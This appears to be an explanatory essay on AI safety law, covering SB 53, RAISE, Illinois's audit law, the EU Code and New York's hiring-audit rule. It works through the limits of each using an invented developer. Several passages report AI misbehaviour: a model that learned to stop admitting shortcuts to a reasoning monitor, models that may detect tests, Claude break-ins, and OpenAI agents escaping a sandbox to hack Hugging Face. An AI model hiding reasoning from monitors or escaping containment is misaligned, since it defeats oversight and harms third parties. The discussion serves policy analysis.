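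Training adjusts a model to earn more reward and fewer penalties. When the penalty applies to the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid it by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training does not favour either. The 61% fall therefore reflects a change in what the model wrote and possibly also a change in its behaviour.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a regulator. Larkfield's model cheats on 40 of 100 programming tasks and admits it in its reasoning on 36 of them. After more training, it still cheats on 40 tasks but admits it on only 14. Admissions have fallen by 61%, but the regulator is worse off because the monitor now misses 26 cases of cheating, up from four.

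Google's example comes from one training run, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. It also concerns ordinary shortcuts, not attempts to escape human control. But Anthropic, too, has exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure, "quite a lot" according to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report.

Google could see what had gone wrong only because it had a way to detect shortcuts that the model did not mention. A regulator that relied only on the model's admissions would have recorded a success. Google says this is why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. A reluctant developer facing a legal limit on admissions would have a strong incentive to penalise what its models write, and might not look for the shortcuts they no longer mentioned.

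### A low risk that nobody could demonstrate

Since no single test can settle whether a model is safe, developers increasingly combine many kinds of evidence into a written argument. Anthropic's August report does this for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims were wrong.

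Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" rating on four weaker claims, each rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if the evidence for each is independent. The true error rates are unknown, but suppose each kind of evidence would fail to reveal a badly misaligned model three times in ten. If these failures were independent, all four would occur together less than once in a hundred times. But if a model that recognises tests could distort all four kinds of evidence at once, the chance of missing the problem would stay close to three in ten.

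Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

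This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and the changes it prompted were minor.

The finding fits METR's other reviews of Anthropic. Early in the year, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but considered several supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research.

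Limited capability is only temporarily reassuring, because developers are working hard to remove the limits. Relying on it also requires somebody to measure what a model cannot do. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. The tasks were too easy to set an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate several weeks of leading research, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

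By November, METR was less sure how much safety margin remained. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

If a rule allowed a release unless someone found good evidence of serious danger, Anthropic's models would pass, but so might a dangerous model that nobody knew how to test. If the rule instead required developers to rule out severe misalignment, the August report would fail, even though the reviewers thought the risk was low. Anthropic publishes more about its risks than most developers, so many of its competitors would probably fail too. The stricter rule would in effect halt releases until the science improved. People who fear a catastrophe may see that halt as the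 rule's main advantage, while people who think current models are safe will see it as a major sacrifice for little benefit.

### Measuring the company instead

Some supporters of regulation answer that the law can regulate things around a model that are easier to check than the model's safety, such as security, staffing, incident reports and access for outside testers. This argument is similar to the case for management rules.

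Security is probably the aspect of AI safety that a rule can measure best. A regulator can hire specialists to try to steal a model's weights, and the company's locks and networks will work the same way during a test as at any other time. Staff might be more careful if they knew about the test, but the regulator can run it unannounced. Good security reduces the danger of theft whatever the company thinks of the rule, though it does not show how the model will behave.

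Staffing is the easiest to count, but a regulator learns much less from it. A law could require Larkfield to employ 50 safety researchers, and Larkfield could hire them, give them no say over releases and assign them to improving the product. Those hires would be symbolic compliance, as were some of the offices that Edelman studied.

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three break-ins. The search had missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious.

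A company that searched less thoroughly would have reported three incidents, or none. If a regulator treated a high count as a sign of danger, it would punish companies for searching, as OSHA would have done if it had judged workplaces only by their injury logs. The regulator would do better to ask how a company searched and to sample the records itself. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as an incident, and a review by Claude could miss behaviour that Claude does not recognise as wrong.

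Access for testers is different because the regulator does not need to know in advance what to look for. METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms of access matter. In June, METR was mostly limited to using the model and seeing how it performed. For the October review, it could read a confidential report but could not inspect the evidence behind it. For the November reviews, Anthropic gave METR a large amount of private data.

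That still left the public dependent on METR's judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say what kind of evidence was missing. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

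For this reason, Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then draw their own conclusions and notice when an evaluator was too friendly to the company that gave it access. Competitors could also copy methods that worked. But Anthropic's concern may be genuine, since details that help a rival oversee its models may also help the rival build stronger ones.

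Rules of this kind can measure a company's conduct much better than a model's safety. They can make theft less likely and give outsiders a better chance of discovering a problem. A regulator that certified a model as safe because its developer had good security, enough staff and complete records would be claiming more than it knew.

### Did aviation and medicine wait for the science?

A common reply to these doubts is that regulators have never waited for a finished science of safety. On this view, standards in aviation and medicine came first, and the pressure to meet them produced much of the science. Waiting for good measures of AI safety would then be a mistake, because reluctant developers have little reason to invent them until a law makes them necessary.

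This argument has a good deal of historical support. The United States began certifying aircraft and licensing pilots in the 1920s, when engineers understood little about many of the ways an aircraft could fail. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The first modern randomised trial, of a treatment for tuberculosis, came ten years later. In 1962 Congress also required evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, which made rigorous trials a routine part of drug development.

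The early standards had serious gaps. American regulators later reviewed the drugs they had approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged nearly a third of them ineffective. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in Britain in 1952 with official approval, and two broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet's body in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. The manufacturer had done its own fatigue test, but on a section it had already put under unusually high pressure. The high pressure had toughened the metal, so the section lasted far longer than a real aircraft would.

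The Comet's maker acted in good faith but used a bad measure, which the crashes exposed. Aviation became safe partly because investigators can usually find the cause of a crash from the wreckage and have it fixed in every similar aircraft. AI developers can learn from accidents in a similar way, as in the investigations of Claude's break-ins. But this works only while the accidents are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice. People who worry about losing control of AI fear a first disaster that would leave no chance to correct the rule.

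The comparison with metal and medicines is also weaker because an AI model, unlike them, may detect that it is being tested. Drug trials face a similar problem with patients, who may report feeling better because they expect to get better. Medical researchers deal with this by giving some patients a dummy treatment and not telling anyone who received which. AI testers have no equally dependable way to keep a model from detecting a test.

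The pace of AI development also makes it hard to write a lasting test into law. American drug law took 24 years to move from requiring evidence that a drug was safe to requiring evidence that it worked, but the chemistry of an approved drug stayed the same throughout. In June, METR's hardest software tasks could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities, and by November METR was reviewing how much AI had sped up the development of that model's successors. A law that named those 38 tasks as its test would soon have been out of date.

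A law can require evidence before anyone knows what a passing result should be, so none of these differences is a reason to wait. Cotra expects the industry will eventually need shared technical standards and uniform enforcement, but thinks far more evidence has to come first. The early history of drug regulation suggests that a legal duty can make companies gather such evidence when they otherwise would not. It also suggests that the first approvals will include many mistakes, which regulators can correct only if they keep the evidence and review it again.

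## What do AI laws require of a developer who does only the minimum?

*Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a guide posted on LessWrong, reduces the laws of the European Union, California and New York to two basic requirements. A developer must write and follow its own safety framework, and it must report certain facts about its models and any serious incidents. These requirements leave many decisions to the developer, and a reluctant one will choose whatever takes the least effort and money.

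Suppose Larkfield had $600 million in revenue last year and trained its only model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, the calculations a computer performs during training. It would fall under the strictest duties in California, New York and Illinois, which apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's usual threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, and it applies regardless of revenue. METR (2026) compares the state and European laws in detail. The table also includes the White House's voluntary agreement with AI companies.

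| Regime | Main duties | What Larkfield decides | What it risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report grave incidents | Which tests to run and what counts as passing | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports | The same | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
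| Illinois, from January 2027 (framework and audit from January 2028) | The same as California, with faster incident reports and a yearly outside audit | The same, and which auditor to hire | Fines similar to California's |
| European Union, since August 2025 (enforcement from August 2026) | Assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | How to do this, unless the regulator objects | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
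| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | None unless it joins | Whether to join | No fine |

### California: write a plan and follow it

California's law, SB 53, is a cut-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what lawmakers dropped. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to have safeguards ready before training began, and to hire outside auditors every year. Its fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for repeat violations. If Larkfield had spent $200 million on computing power for training, its first fine could have been as much as $20 million.

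Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws, shows that it is mainly a management rule. Larkfield must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten topics. The framework must describe how Larkfield judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about a model that could, and how it reviews those decisions before a release. It must also cover Larkfield's use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

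A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Larkfield can leave smaller harms out of its framework, such as bad medical advice that injures one patient.

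SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Larkfield could write that it will give every model the 200-question microbiology test and treat any score below 60% as safe enough. The statute doesn't require the two-month test, set a maximum acceptable risk or let the state block a release. The list of topics stops Larkfield from leaving a subject out, but a few vague sentences on each might be enough. Lawmakers knew this, and wrote that they meant to create more transparency and that safety would "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

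Once Larkfield publishes a promise, however, it has to keep it. Suppose its framework did promise the two-month test, and the company skipped it to beat a rival. Only California's Attorney General could sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The test costs $4 million, and waiting for the results could cost tens of millions more, so a company that cared only about money would skip it even if it were certain to be caught. Claiming to have run the test would be a further violation, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework.

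The penalty matters less than it seems, because Larkfield can avoid it by promising only the weekend test.

A company that has promised too much can also weaken its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the new version can be less strict than the old one. Larkfield could cite competition as its justification. On a plain reading of the law, it could drop the two-month test, release the model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later, though a court might decide that the old version still applied until then.

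Having to justify a change in public may still discourage some companies. Employees, journalists and rivals can compare the two versions, and Larkfield cannot claim that the weaker test is just as good if its managers know otherwise. But SB 53 excuses false statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a manager who sincerely thinks biological weapons are a far-fetched risk can say so. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which showed that even a company that depends on its reputation for safety will sometimes accept the embarrassment.

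If Larkfield had earned only $400 million, it would not need a framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause covers only the larger companies. Other laws apply to companies of every size, so someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence.

### What Larkfield must report

By the time it releases a new model, Larkfield must publish a transparency report. The report must include routine details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Larkfield must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If none took part, it can say so. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

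A reader of Larkfield's report would learn that the model scored, say, 54% on a multiple-choice test. An expert might recognise that the test is weak. Without the law, nobody outside the company would have known even that much. But readers would not learn how the model would do in the two-month test, because Larkfield has never run it.

Larkfield does not need a transparency report for a model that it uses but does not release, because the law counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company can use it. It must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless Larkfield tells the office in writing that it has chosen "another reasonable schedule." An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made such assessments public, but under the final law they are confidential.

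Larkfield must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larkfield must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of the model's weights or loss of control of the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by the model to get around its developer's monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

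New York and Illinois allow 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and they define such incidents similarly, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The European Union's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can use to comply with EU law, covers more kinds of event. The table applies these rules to three invented incidents.

| What Larkfield discovers | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
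|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves have copied the model's weights, but nobody has been hurt | No report required | No report required | 5 days |
| The model has seriously disrupted a power grid, causing $50 million of damage and no injuries | Probably no report required | Probably no report required | 2 days |
| Larkfield lost control of the model and a person died | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |

The most worrying gap is that the state laws don't require Larkfield to report the theft right away. A stolen model could help someone make a weapon months later, and by the time the laws required a report, the warning would be of little use. Larkfield is free to report the theft sooner, but a company that does only the minimum would not.

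The incident reports that developers file with California are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that leaves out company names. Outsiders will see how many incidents companies reported, but will find it hard to tell whether a particular developer reports unusually few.

### Employees who disagree

SB 53 relies heavily on what companies write about themselves, so it needs people who can contradict them. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Larkfield may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger" through catastrophic risk. It must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone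 who uses it, and pass the reports to its directors each quarter. If an employee shows in court that making a report contributed to their firing, Larkfield must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

These protections are strong for an employee with proof that Larkfield faked a test score, but they may do much less for an engineer who thinks the weekend test is useless. Using a poor test is legal if the framework promises nothing better, and without a better test the engineer may have no specific danger to report. The protections also exclude contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill, so specialists hired for a few weeks to attack a company's model might have to rely on other laws.

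Illinois's law may go further and protect an employee who goes to the press. METR notes that part of the law bars retaliation for disclosing a violation in good faith, without limiting who may receive the disclosure.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a much stricter bill than California's. Before the bill became law, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that this version would ban the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. The ban would have set a real minimum level of safety, but a vague one that left courts to decide which risks were unreasonable. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had also passed an audit requirement, which was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced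 by the industry.

The final law, known as the RAISE Act, is close to California's and no longer bans unreasonable risk. From 1 January 2027, Larkfield will have to publish a more detailed framework than California requires and report critical incidents faster, to an office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The extra detail makes it somewhat harder to comply by publishing a page of generalities, but Larkfield could still comply by describing its weekend test in detail and running no other tests.

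Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill. From January 2027, Larkfield must file a disclosure statement with the state to operate its model there, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, about 0.06% of Larkfield's revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework and the audit become compulsory in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law sets a separate maximum fine for repeat violations.

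Every year, Larkfield will have to hire an auditor who understands frontier model safety and has no financial interest in the company. It cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. It must give the auditor access to whatever they reasonably need, though it may require them to read sensitive documents on its premises without copying them. The auditor then reports whether Larkfield has substantially complied, explains any important departures from the rules, recommends corrections and assesses the company's internal controls. Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

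The audit checks whether Larkfield did what it promised, not whether the model is safe. If Larkfield promised the weekend test in its framework, ran it and published the result, the auditor should find full compliance. An auditor would be much more useful if Larkfield had skipped the test or made up the score, since California has no routine check that would catch either. But Larkfield still chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope for another contract next year.

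MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI supports them as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A company in Larkfield's position would probably write one framework that satisfied all three states. It might not have to do so for long, because a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would override all three laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from summer 2026.

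### The European Union: persuade the regulator

The EU's AI Act would apply to Larkfield only if it offered its model in Europe. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm on a large scale. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it.

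The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model adequately from theft. The law states these duties briefly and in general terms. The Code of Practice spells out one way to meet them, and Larkfield may choose whether to sign it.

Most large developers have signed the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral accepted all of it. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, and Meta refused to sign any of it. A developer that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so if Larkfield refused, it would have to design and defend its own method. The Commission has offered signatories more legal certainty and less paperwork,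 which may attract even a company that cares little about safety.

If Larkfield signed the Code, its weekend test would be hard to defend. The Code calls for giving evaluators enough time, computing power and access to the model, including versions with few or no trained refusals where security allows. It recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Larkfield would also need independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model was similarly safe to an earlier one, and its most capable models would need outside evaluation at least every six months. The two-month test comes much closer to what the Code calls for.

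Before selling the model in Europe, Larkfield would send the AI Office a report explaining what the model can do, how the company assessed it and why the remaining risk is acceptable. As in California, the company proposes how much risk to accept, but in Europe a regulator reads its argument and can reject it. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, and it needs enough skilled staff to use them well.

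The Code does set a minimum for security. Larkfield must at least aim to stop theft by insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company, and by outsiders who do not work for a government. A signatory could meet this minimum and remain vulnerable to theft by a foreign intelligence service.

Many of the Code's other requirements depend on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which leave room for minimal compliance. Larkfield could argue that a short evaluation was appropriate because biological weapons were an unlikely danger. Unlike in California, though, it could not simply decide the question in its own favour.

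For Larkfield, 3% of worldwide turnover is $18 million. That is 18 times California's maximum for a single violation and more than the cost of the $4 million test, but less than the $30 million or more that the company might lose by waiting two months. An order to withdraw the model could cost far more than any of these amounts, so it is probably the stronger threat.

In Europe, the regulator learns more than the public does. A signatory gives its full framework and model reports to the AI Office, but has to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, Larkfield must publish its framework on its website, but no official has to judge whether it is any good. Researchers comparing developers' safety tests will find the Californian documents more useful.

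European rules require more explanation in incident reports than California's do. A signatory has to identify the root cause, describe the chain of events, send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a case that OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, but warns that the legal obligation to disclose such events has important limits. A more reluctant company might have looked for a way to avoid reporting it.

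### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which a group of AI companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

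Larkfield is not one of the six, so it can ignore all of this. If it joined, it would have an auditor a year before Illinois required one. The auditor's effectiveness would depend on what Larkfield let it see, and on whether the new standards covered the quality of safety tests or only whether certain offices and procedures existed. Larkfield could meet a requirement for a safety team by giving three employees a new title. Companies' public record on the White House's 2023 commitments was mixed.

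The Accord could still influence companies outside it. If investors or government customers came to expect developers to use outside auditors, Larkfield might hire one to avoid looking careless, much as American employers copied one another's equal-opportunity offices.

### Trust but verify

Supporters of California's approach call it "trust but verify", an idea first set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Because AI changes so quickly, governments that write detailed rules now may lock in bad ones, but if they wait, people may come to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions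 because they have most of the expertise, and it requires them to disclose enough for others to check their work.

Mandated transparency has support beyond people who want strict regulation. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Bailey calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to American securities law. A company that sells shares must describe its business honestly, but buyers and others, not officials, judge whether the shares are a good investment.

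The comparison with shares also suggests a weakness, because Larkfield's customers have less reason than investors to study the disclosures. An investor who misjudges a company loses mostly their own money, but if customers misjudge Larkfield's model, the victims of a biological attack could be people who never used it.

Critics object that these laws enforce only what a company chose to promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". The objection is strongest for a reluctant developer. A more careful rival might promise the two-month test and cut it short by a week, while Larkfield promises the weekend test and completes it. California could then fine the rival, whose model has had far more scrutiny, but could do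 nothing to Larkfield, so a lawyer would advise either company to promise less.

Singer and colleagues would accept part of this criticism. They call SB 53 a first step and say more should follow. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it learns of serious incidents. They were also somewhat close to the companies and officials involved when they wrote. One of them now works at Anthropic, and another at the California office that receives incident reports.

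SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company or test a model. The state depends on published documents, incident reports, employees who come forward and whatever general powers the Attorney General has to investigate. These may be enough to expose a company that lies. The first disputes over whether developers had followed their own frameworks began within months of the law taking effect.

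Even minimal compliance produces some useful evidence. If Larkfield publishes a framework that relies on a weekend test, lawmakers can see that a company with $600 million in revenue considers that test sufficient, and they can compare it with what other developers do. Before SB 53, Larkfield could have kept its methods secret. But the evidence can lead to a better rule only if the legislature acts on it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. The department does not have to advise on whether the tests in developers' frameworks are any good.

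## What happened when AI rules were first tested?

New York City's Local Law 144 was an early test of leaving key decisions to companies, an approach California later applied to frontier models. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use software to score or rank job applicants. It made New York the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Most of these employers buy their software rather than develop it, but the law largely let them judge whether it applied to them, much as SB 53 lets Larkfield judge which tests are good enough.

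### Employers who published nothing

Suppose Larkfield hires engineers in New York and uses software that scores every applicant. Under Local Law 144, Larkfield must have an independent auditor check the software every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the software at least ten business days before using it. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of the men and 21% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7.

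The law sets no minimum ratio, so Larkfield could publish its ratio of 0.7 and keep using the software. But American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published figure against the company. If Larkfield used the software without publishing the ratio and the city caught it, the fine would be up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. The fines could pass half a million dollars in a year because each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

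Larkfield may also be able to stay silent legally. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Larkfield could give the score a weight of 30%, and an interview and a work sample 35% each. Larkfield would still reject some applicants because of their scores, but it would not have to audit the software or tell anyone about it.

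For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

These counts do not mean that about 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that their use falls outside the city's definition. An outsider who finds nothing on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether it complied, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

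Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be because the software is fair, or because employers with worse results kept them private. The published audits cannot show which explanation is right, for the same reason that the injury rates of OSHA's volunteers could not show whether its programme worked.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

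A more determined regulator could have found more problems under the same law, so weak enforcement caused this part of the failure. Relying on complaints was a particularly poor choice, because applicants who never learn about the software have no reason to complain about it. An employer that doesn't disclose its software is therefore less likely to get caught than one that posts a flawed notice.

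The rule's definition is flawed, and better inspectors could only partly make up for that. They could ask Larkfield how much weight it gives its scores, but if the answer was 30%, they could do nothing more. Nobody knows how many employers were evading the law, how many had honestly concluded that it did not cover them, and how many used no such software.

### OpenAI interprets its own promise

SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to decide that the law does not apply to it, because the thresholds are based on computing power and revenue. But the developer still has to interpret its own safety framework. A public dispute over such an interpretation began about a month after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

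OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for this model, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

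| | Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When does the framework require the safeguards? | When a model's cybersecurity risk is high | When high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? | Yes | No, because it did not show long-range autonomy |
| What if the wording was unclear? | OpenAI should have clarified it before the release | OpenAI clarified it in the safety report that came out with the model |

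Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who later listed Anthropic's lapses, read the documents and found them unambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

A developer that interprets its own framework in effect decides what the law requires of it. Suppose Larkfield promised the two-month test for any model "with advanced biological skills". Its next model has such skills, and its rival is about to release. Larkfield could announce that it had always meant only those models that can also run a laboratory without help, and so avoid admitting that it had lowered its standard. If it called the new wording a clarification, it could also argue that the change was not material, and so did not require the public justification that SB 53 demands for material changes.

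Contract law has a partial remedy for vague wording. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the side that wrote it, which gives the writer a reason to be clear. A California court might treat safety frameworks the same way, but SB 53 does not require it to. If courts instead accept any reasonable reading, vague promises will be safer for a developer than precise ones.

OpenAI at least published its reading on the day of the release, which let critics challenge it. It may also have intended the narrower reading from the start, since a model that can hack but cannot work alone for long is less able to cause harm by itself.

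Even on OpenAI's reading, the case depends on weak evidence. The company said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts agreed. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks independently. A framework could require the safeguards unless the developer shows that a model lacks autonomy, which would impose safeguards on many harmless models if the tests are poor. OpenAI wrote the framework and applied it as requiring safeguards only once the developer finds that the model has autonomy. With poor tests, that approach would miss some dangerous models.

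California's Attorney General could seek penalties for a violation, but the office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling has settled the matter. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke its promise and the state has taken no visible action. If OpenAI complied, as it says it did, the weakness is that the law doesn't require anyone to check that a framework is clear before a company relies on it.

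SB 53 made the argument a legal one. A year earlier, OpenAI would have risked only embarrassment by misreading its own framework. Now it had to tell reporters it was confident that it had complied with a state law, and the exact wording mattered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its experimental models could hack computers. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in a "sandbox" that was supposed to isolate them. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI tools and data. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*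 describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together.

According to the complaint, OpenAI said it did not realise it had lost control until Hugging Face told the company days later. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July.

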